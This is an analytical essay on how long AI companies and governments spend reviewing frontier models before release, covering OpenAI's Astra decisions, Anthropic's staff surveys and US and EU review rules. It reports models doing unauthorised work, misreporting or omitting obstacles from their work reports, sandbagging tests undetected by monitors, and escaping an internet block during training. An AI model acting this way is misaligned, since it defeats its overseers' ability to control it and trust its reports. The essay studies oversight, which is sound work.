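The gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 was also 28 days. That does not mean OpenAI had reached the threshold, because a release is not necessarily a generation, and the threshold also requires that the fast pace last for months and that an AI model cause it. OpenAI concluded in July that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached even the lower High threshold for self-improvement. Still, its reviewers have had to handle releases four weeks apart at least once, though the changes between those models were presumably smaller than a full generation.

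If a panel deliberates for 7 days on each generation, as in the hypothetical release described earlier, its review takes up 5% of a 140-day generation and 25% of a 28-day one. A panel reviewing one model at a time could still keep up at the faster pace. Learning from one generation before judging the next would be harder, because the panel would have only four weeks. Any evidence that takes longer to gather, such as a laboratory study or a record of misuse, would arrive too late to inform that judgment.

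The lagging indicator would also warn too late. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on GreaterWrong, points out that OpenAI defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months". The post estimates that if "several months" means six, the equivalent of roughly three years of progress would accumulate before the indicator was met. The correct figure is about two and a half years, because 26 weeks at five times the 2024 pace is equivalent to 130 weeks. By then, the reviewers would have judged about six generations at a speed that OpenAI thinks its oversight might not withstand.

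The leading indicator also comes too late, according to the critique, because a model would meet it only after surpassing the best human AI researchers. OpenAI gives no test for it, so somebody has to judge whether a model is a superhuman scientist. According to the same post, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator, so that judgment would probably fall to OpenAI's own staff.

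### Reused work or a fixed date

If reviews are in fact short, a good reason may be that much of the work already exists. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 System Card* reports that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, so reviewers could compare it with a stronger model that the company had already assessed. OpenAI added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 19 days after publishing it. A week later it added another on dots, agents powered by Astra. Starting from nothing each time would waste reviewers' attention on questions they had already answered.

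A less comfortable explanation is that the company sets the release date first and reviewers get whatever time is left. Two pieces of evidence support this: OpenAI reportedly planned a launch party before the GPT-4o results were in, and Anthropic has mentioned time pressure, which implies a deadline. But a deadline can still move if the findings are bad enough, as when OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release. A company could reuse old work for minor models, rush a few major ones and stop when a result is alarming.

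What happens when tests finish late would help to separate the two explanations. Let $t$ be the day the tests end, $L$ the release day and $r$ the time left for judgment. If the release has to follow directly from the review, then

$$r = L - t$$

Say the company planned 7 days of judgment and the tests run 5 days late. If $L$ is fixed, $r$ falls to 2 days. If the reviewers keep their 7 days, $L$ moves by 5. One case could have some special cause, but over ten or so releases it should become clear whether late tests usually cut into the review or push back the launch. (Releases that were waiting for safeguards anyway would have to be left out.)

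If reuse explains the short reviews, review length should also vary with how new the model is. A near copy of an earlier model might need an afternoon, and a model with a new kind of hacking ability might need weeks. If both get three days, the launch schedule is the more likely explanation. It would also help to know how often the SAG asked for more evidence, especially a deep dive, and whether the launch then waited for it.

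Even honest reuse can repeat earlier mistakes. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. HealthBench doesn't decide whether a model crosses a capability threshold, but a similar mistake in a hacking or biology test could carry over into the next model's review, where people in a hurry would have little reason to look for it.

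OpenAI promises to document the reports sent to the SAG and the group's decisions and reasoning, so it probably has most of the dates needed for these comparisons. It could publish them some months after each release without revealing much to competitors.

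## Cases where the finding was ambiguous

Companies usually explain a finding in detail only when a model has alarmed them or left them unsure. The few cases they have described are still the best evidence outsiders have of how companies judge findings, and the fullest account concerns Astra.

### Astra in August 2026

In early August, OpenAI's internal tests showed a large advance in Astra's coding and hacking. OpenAI considered the results together with expert assessments and concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. Under its framework, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

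Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. That result was hard to interpret because details of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data, and because the first route to the Critical level is about unknown flaws. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws, more recently made public, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days. OpenAI didn't date this work, but the new test's name includes "June–August 2026", so staff probably finished it around the time of the first announcement or later.

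Specialists also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that could run commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results leave little doubt that Astra is very good at hacking, but they don't quite match the definition. The threshold requires "many" systems, and the examples OpenAI published cover only browser software and one operating system. OpenAI also called the assessments "expert-led" without explaining how much the experts steered the model, which matters because the threshold is about working without human help. Someone therefore had to judge that Astra would do as well on other systems and without steering. That seems a fair inference, because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily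 defended software.

OpenAI's posts attribute both the August and September conclusions to the company and don't name the people who reached them. Under the framework, the SAG would have advised and the CEO or a delegate would have decided.

### Where the 27 days went

OpenAI announced its doubts on 7 August and began the release on 3 September.

| Period | Length | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
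| Up to the night of 6 August | "the past few days" | tests, expert assessments and the finding that it could not rule out the Critical level |
| 7 August to 1 September | 25 days | more tests, new safeguards, confirmation of the Critical level and a finding that the safeguards were sufficient |
| 1 to 3 September | 2 days | no further decision, only the start of the release |

The first judgment took a few days at most, including tests, and was finished before the 27 days began. By 1 September, OpenAI had also judged that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It made both of these judgments during the middle 25 days, alongside the testing and engineering, but hasn't published a date for either. Judgment could have taken anywhere from a few hours to most of that period.

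It probably caused little of the delay. OpenAI attributed the delay to work on its protections. Staff retrained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, extended the monitoring of risky accounts, and added a system that can stop Astra when it seems to be doing something unauthorised. If the SAG then needed four days with the finished safeguards, as in the hypothetical release described earlier, that would be 15% of the 27 days. The estimate depends on OpenAI's explanation of its own delay, and a company would rather attribute a delay to engineering work than admit it was indecisive.

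OpenAI took a few days to say that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and up to 25 more days to say that it had. The first statement triggered most of the stricter internal controls, so it mattered more for safety inside the company than the second.

### How the release judgment has held up

OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

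The evidence is less clear on whether the safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into disallowed hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model's training, leaving classifiers and monitors to catch them. OpenAI published no pass mark for this test, so readers can see that Astra improved but can't tell whether 91.5% was enough.

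OpenAI also relied on evidence that Astra stays within its instructions. OpenAI staff set "honeypots", bait targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. Astra never went after them, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of tests. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the older model's figure as 48% for what looks like the same kind of test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Later in September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, UK AISI found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The tests differed, so this finding doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but it makes that result less reassuring.

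The LessWrong post *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls several of the system card's claims about Astra's alignment unjustified.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. With Astra, OpenAI paused only the activities that did not meet its new controls. On 18 August, it reported that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of other jobs were still on hold.

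OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It linked that pause to the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the pause is poor evidence about how OpenAI applied this rule.

OpenAI arguably complied with the framework. In August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level, but it doesn't mention a halt for them. Even where the halt applies, it lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, and the company listed stricter controls in the same post as the finding. A complete halt would also have stopped the tests and safety training that OpenAI needed to decide what to do next. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

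The argument that OpenAI reinterpreted the rule starts with the word "halt". Most readers would take it to mean that training stops, but some of Astra's training continued. In late May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, and by 18 August the company had not yet made the update it had expected to make before this point. It therefore set its standard for Critical models through blog posts and internal requirements, while it was already handling the case that the standard was meant to govern.

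It isn't clear that the standard was complete when OpenAI announced its doubts. The company wrote on 18 August that it had defined stronger security requirements in the weeks since the break-in and had started to implement them. If it was still defining them after 7 August, Astra's training may have continued for some days without the standard that the rule required.

The disagreement is over the meaning of "specified". OpenAI complied almost at once if it only had to write down some controls that it considered adequate, but it probably did not comply if it needed a standard that somebody else could check. The framework gives examples of safeguards for the High level and none for the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on GreaterWrong, argues that even at the High level it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

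The second reading is more persuasive, because a rule that a company can satisfy by writing a list on the same day would rarely halt anything. Still, OpenAI didn't ignore the danger. By its own account, the new security requirements were very costly and delayed its research, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability. Outsiders can't tell how much of this OpenAI would have done without the framework, since the break-in had given it a separate, pressing reason to act.

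### Precautionary classifications

Unlike Astra, three earlier models went out on precaution alone.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of stronger protections against weapons misuse and theft of the model. In one trial, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that its earlier models crossed the capability threshold for these protections. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, but it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold.

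OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology. In February 2026 the company did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

| Model | What remained uncertain | Who decides under the company's policy | Decision | What followed |
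|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | whether its help with weapons was enough to cross the threshold | CEO and RSO | release under ASL-3 | Anthropic used ASL-3 for later leading models too |
| ChatGPT agent | whether it could meaningfully help a novice | CEO or a delegate, advised by the SAG | release with High safeguards for biology | OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High too |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | whether it could automate whole cyberattacks | CEO or a delegate, advised by the SAG | release with High safeguards for hacking | OpenAI strengthened these safeguards with each launch |

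The companies did not report how long these reviews took. The classification of ChatGPT agent probably did little to delay its release, because OpenAI had already begun to prepare. In June 2025, the month before the release, OpenAI had described its planned safeguards for biology because it saw its models approaching the High level.

A "cannot rule out" finding helps because reviewers can agree on it even when they disagree about how likely a model is to have crossed a threshold. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance at 30% and another at 70%. If the company adds safeguards only when crossing is more likely than not, they disagree about what to do and may spend weeks arguing over the tests. If it adds safeguards whenever the chance is at least 5%, both reviewers want them and don't have to settle whose estimate is right.

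Reviewers can have the same dispute at the 5% line. If one estimates 3% and the other 10%, they are stuck again, and they may have even less evidence to settle it. But as models improve, each series reaches the 5% line before the 50% line, so the company has the dispute earlier, over a weaker model. That is better because a mistake about a weaker model is likely to do less damage.

Precautions also cause ongoing disruption and expense, which would be unnecessary if the model turned out to be harmless. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its extra checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity. It estimates that its internal monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

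A precautionary classification is also hard to reverse. Anthropic said it could remove or adjust Opus 4's protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. But its staff would first need the convincing evidence they had failed to find before release. By then they would usually have a stronger model to assess, so they would have little reason to re-examine the older one.

Precaution is much easier at the High level than at the Critical level. A company that already has High safeguards can apply them to one more model for little extra money or time. If "cannot rule out Critical" meant a complete halt, reviewers would face strong pressure either to find the model below Critical or to interpret the halt narrowly. OpenAI admitted its doubts about Astra within a day, then limited the resulting disruption by halting only part of the work.

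### Asking the staff

Developers sometimes rule out a capability mainly on the basis of opinion. Anthropic's earlier policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of the automated tests for this capability that the tests could no longer rule it out. The Opus 4.6 system card therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

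The survey asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. In the final count, nobody thought it could. Respondents doubted that it could manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities, or understand the company's priorities well enough to make trade-offs.

Five of the 16 initially answered that the model could or probably could do this. Some of them had given other answers that seemed to contradict this one, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

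Clearing up misunderstandings is sensible, but Anthropic described no similar follow-up with the 11 people who had said no, some of whom may also have had a different threshold in mind. Rechecking only the answers that count against a rule-out can only move the total towards a rule-out.

The sample is small as well. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random, a result of zero would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a share of staff who disagreed as high as

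$$1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 17\%$$

More respondents would shrink that figure, but the survey would still measure only what employees believe. Their answers to a more concrete question, how much the model raised their own productivity, ranged from 30% to 700%. People who disagree that much about their own work may not reliably forecast what the model could do in three months. They also work for a company that earns money from releasing it.

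People who use the model every day are worth asking because they see it lose track of a project over a week, which a test lasting a few hours would miss. These users are probably the best source once the automated tests have stopped working.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, its next major model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of better scaffolding. The share giving these concerning answers, five of 18, was about the same as in the first count for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would bring the numbers down, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time held none. It had other grounds for setting the answers aside, and again concluded that the model was below its threshold for automating research.

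OpenAI reached the opposite result in November 2026, when it decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had met its High threshold for self-improvement. A model meets this threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer thezvi praised OpenAI for admitting that the model had met the threshold. The admission added little to OpenAI's obligations, because at this level the framework requires only security controls of the High standard, which OpenAI already needed for a model that was High in biology and Critical in hacking.

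OpenAI must have judged the September release, GPT-6 Astra, to be below that level. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing, at least when staff pushed it to evade them. This is a problem for ruling out any capability on the basis of low scores, but it doesn't cast doubt on the hacking finding, since a model can't fake a working attack by underperforming. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra was underperforming on purpose when nobody asked it to.

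### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model sometimes did unauthorised work and sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that this deceptive behaviour was more common than in the model's predecessor.

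The decision was a judgment call because the model had also improved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets hard. Training a model to persist can also make it more likely to push past limits it should respect, so OpenAI had to weigh the improvement against that risk. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on describing its work to users.

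OpenAI has not disclosed how long that judgment took or who made it. The company kept the underlying model for more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

OpenAI's stated grounds for refusing the release were about what the model tends to do, not what it is capable of. But OpenAI had named unauthorised actions by the model itself as one of the two ways in which a model with Astra's hacking ability could cause severe harm, so a tendency that would be a nuisance in a weaker model undermines the safeguards on a Critical one.

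The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. That was 50 days after the news of the shelving and 75 days after the first Astra. The 75-day gap is longer than OpenAI's earlier average of 53 days but slightly shorter than the 77 days before GPT-5.6.

It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the faults for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. In passages that thezvi quotes from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds close to one of GPT-6.1's faults. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect and only a little worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have changed its standard for release. Outsiders can't tell unless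 OpenAI publishes that standard and the scores of all three models.

OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Asianet Newsable noted that the news broke just before the company's annual developer conference and in the same week as a scheduled Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI had also just paused training and some testing of its most capable models, so an October launch might have slipped anyway. None of this means the stated grounds were false, but refusing to release the model hurt OpenAI less than it usually would, and it made the company look careful.

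The incident behind that pause gives a rare measurement of how long people took to act on a warning. On 20 September, a different model got around a block on internet access during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reported that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. If this was a highest-priority alert, the delay was about five times the 30 minutes OpenAI allows. Staff may have restricted the model before stopping the whole run, but the delay suggests that a short deadline doesn't guarantee a quick decision.

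### Cases that nobody has described

In almost all of these cases the company was cautious, or could say that it was. Companies may usually be cautious when they are unsure, or they may mostly publish the cases in which they were cautious. If an outsider saw five published decisions, all of them cautious, they couldn't tell whether there had been six ambiguous findings in total or fifty.

The biggest gap in the public record is rule-outs, the cases where reviewers decide that a model is safely below a threshold. If the reviewers disagreed before reaching that decision, the company has little reason to say so. Anthropic's account of its five dissenting employees is an exception. OpenAI's framework lets the company summarise or redact its published findings where necessary, for example to protect its intellectual property, so it could omit a disagreement within the SAG without breaking any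 rule.

A mistaken rule-out is even less likely to become public, because the company would first have to discover the mistake. OpenAI's underestimate of the model that broke into Hugging Face became known because the model had attacked an outside company.

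## Review by governments and outside evaluators

Governments and outside evaluators also examine frontier models, often before release. They might catch a mistake that a developer's own staff missed or had reason to overlook, such as OpenAI's underestimate of the model that broke into Hugging Face. Their review also adds a step that may delay the release. In June 2026 the US government got OpenAI to limit the launch of one model and forced Anthropic to withdraw two others, although neither US federal law nor EU law requires official approval before a release.

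### What reviewers may do in law

President Trump signed the main American document, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as the order is titled, concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which of them count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

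Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part. Officials don't have to reach a conclusion in that time, and the order sets no consequence if their conclusion is alarming. It also doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or "preclearance". If an official thought on day 30 that a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the company or use a power in another law.

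The draft order allowed up to 90 days for government review. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that the industry argued the longer period would slow releases. OpenAI's main models have come out 53 days apart on average, so if each review took 90 days, the government would usually have been reviewing one or two of them at a time.

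The signed order's 30-day review period need not delay a release. In the hypothetical release described earlier, a government review that began on day 5 would end on day 35, when the new safeguards are ready. However, the officials would have spent most of the review on an unfinished model and would need some time with the final one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a review could miss dangers if it is too short, if developers decline to take part, or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

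European officials rely more on written reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. Signatories promise to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model in Europe. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the company files an interim one and the office believes the company is acting in good faith. Officials might therefore not receive the full report until three weeks after the model's release.

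Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give developers good reason to review their models carefully, but they don't require a developer to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

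California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. The largest developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on disclosure and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

| Rule | What outsiders get | When | Approval before release |
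|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | access to a covered model, if the developer volunteers | up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | not required |
| EU Code of Practice | report to the AI Office on risks and safeguards | by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | not required |
| California's SB 53 | public report on the model | by release | not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | published safety information and incident reports | from January 2027 | not required |

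OpenAI also supports Illinois' SB 315. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, set out the company's call for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He grouped SB 315 with the California and New York laws as common safeguards on which other states should converge. He also wrote that frontier laboratories still "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks, which suggests that none of the three measures lets a state veto a release.

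The American order is less mild than it looks because departments keep the powers they already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and companies will probably remember that when the same government sends them a voluntary request.

### Testing at the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, does most of the American government's testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. All five agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

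The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards and that CAISI can test models in classified settings. Both make the results easier to interpret. A tester who keeps getting refusals learns about the safeguards rather than what the model could do without them. In a classified setting, testers can use what intelligence agencies know about real attackers, which a company's panel normally can't see.

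By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, or roughly two a month if it began in 2024. This count is little guide to how much CAISI contributes to release decisions, because only some of the assessments were of unreleased models. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic cover testing both before and after release. CAISI has not published how many days each assessment took or how often its conclusions differed from the developer's.

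In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The White House had already told CAISI to take down its announcement of the new agreements. CAISI continued testing, but outsiders could see much less of its work.

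OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role and give it more resources. A developer gains from having one experienced government tester instead of several agencies competing for the job. It may also prefer a tester it already knows over unfamiliar security officials. But CAISI's experience is in doubt, because it has had several leaders in a year. The White House pushed out one director after four days in April, and his successor resigned within months.

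CAISI still had no permanent head in November and still wasn't publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the findings. Others think access to the president could bring the unit more money than its current $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

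Both could happen. More money would pay for more people to read results. But if staff expected the White House to soften their conclusions, they might write them more cautiously. A company that received a reassuring assessment then couldn't be sure how much of it was based on the tests.

Some work has continued in public. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and the best model got about 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. An official would still have to judge how much a model with that score could help a novice make a weapon.

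Reviewers have even more to read when they test agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. Someone has to look at every step. Software can help pick out suspicious steps, but a government unit with few staff will struggle to review several models at once.

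### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they finished by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

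Some of the framework's contents leaked, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". Someone must therefore decide whether a model is covered before anyone can assess its dangers. If the phrase means the best model at the time, a model that needed review in August might not need it in December, even though it could do the same damage.

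The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Review before release matters most for these models because a developer can't withdraw them afterward. Lehane argues for treating them separately because most compete on cost and control, not at the frontier. That is a fair reason to exempt most open models, but not one that reaches the frontier.

Governments have good reason to keep their tests secret. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so governments need their own. But officials could publish the review procedure, including how long a review takes, who makes the finding and what happens if they miss the date, without revealing any test questions. If the procedure stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether a review simply ran late or officials prolonged it because they disliked the company.

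Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported before the companies' briefing that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the framework may have changed little for the five developers with agreements. Any other company would have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing what participation would involve.

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

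The government's first request to limit a launch came before the framework existed.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | | Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 24–25 June | Altman tells staff about the government's request | |
| 26 June | release to a small group of vetted partners | government allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
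| 27 June | | Axios reports that limits on Fable 5 could end within about a week |
| 9 July | public release | |

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 while the administration built its testing framework, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities and its launch plans beforehand. It released the model to vetted partners on 26 June and to the public 13 days later.

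The government's request accounts for only 13 days of the 77-day gap before this model. Without the request, the gap would have been about 64 days, still longer than any other between OpenAI's main models from December 2025 to September 2026.

Officials spent at least some of the 13 days choosing customers. In a memo quoted by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives said the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but they couldn't explain how officials decided.

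Most of the remaining time seems to have gone to developing a release process. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. The company also said it would keep testing, and government experts may have been reviewing evidence of the model's capabilities. Nobody has reported a new finding from those two weeks that would explain why the model was unsafe for the public on 26 June and safe on 9 July.

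If the delay came from setting up a process, later models shouldn't be delayed for the same reason. Astra is weak evidence that they aren't, since OpenAI released it a month after officials finished the framework and attributed Astra's delay to work on OpenAI's own safeguards.

The White House denied having approved anything. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This is correct as a description of the executive order, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, which describes officials approving individual customers. Most likely, OpenAI was legally free to refuse but thought it unwise to do so two weeks after the government had shut off a competitor's models.

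A formal approval would at least identify one party responsible for the decision to release a model. If GPT-5.6 had caused a disaster in July, the government could have pointed out that it never approved the release, and OpenAI could have replied that officials had examined the model and raised no objection.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked the government picking the customers. The company added that this degree of government control should not become permanent, because it kept the model from developers, businesses, security professionals and foreign partners who could have used it. By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory testing and independent assessment. The two positions are compatible, since a published rule for every frontier developer would also bind OpenAI's competitors and would be more predictable than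 a request from two White House offices in the week of a launch.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected instead that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever ran it. Government intervention did postpone GPT-5.6's release, which supports his concern about delay, but testing did not visibly take up the time. If a process with a fixed length and published criteria had existed in June, OpenAI might have had its answer by the 26th.

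Sacks has also complained of too little caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) reported that on 13 June he accused Anthropic of being reckless in releasing Fable 5. To satisfy both complaints, a reviewer would have to work quickly and still be willing to refuse a release.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

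Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying system. Fable 5 is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed for selected users. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable access for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", as quoted by The National (2026). Anthropic turned both models off for all users, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

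Some trusted American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 14 days. Fable 5 was still unavailable on 27 June, so the public had been without it for at least 15 days.

Officials seem to have spent little of that time weighing evidence with the company. Anthropic complained that the department had cited only a vague risk that someone could compromise the models. It said officials had not shown it even a limited jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. Officials may have had classified evidence that they couldn't share, and Anthropic had a reason to make the order look baseless. Still, a developer can't test a finding or fix the problem if it doesn't know what the finding is.

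Outsiders saw a negotiation. TechCentral reported that talks between Anthropic and the government would continue over the weekend of 27 June, and that the two were also in a wider legal and regulatory battle. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the dispute deepened a clash within the government between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over how to respond to AI. Restoring the stronger model first, to a few organisations, looks like a compromise about who could be trusted with it, since a finding that the system was harmless would have justified restoring both models.

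The two delays were about equally long, but a better testing process would have helped OpenAI more than Anthropic. OpenAI waited for officials to work out a procedure, which they now have. Anthropic waited for a dispute to end, and the department had not said what evidence would settle it, so a time limit on reading test results would not have shortened the delay.

### How long evaluators get

Independent evaluators have usually had days or weeks to test a model before its release. METR reported getting an early version of GPT-4.5 about a week before its release in February 2025, and early versions of o3 and o4-mini about three weeks before their release that April. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

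These periods cover everything from setting up the software to writing the conclusions. If an evaluator with three days spends one getting its tests working and another running them, it has one day left to interpret the results and write its conclusions. It also can't follow up on an odd result a week later. Such a short test can still reveal an obvious danger, but it is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

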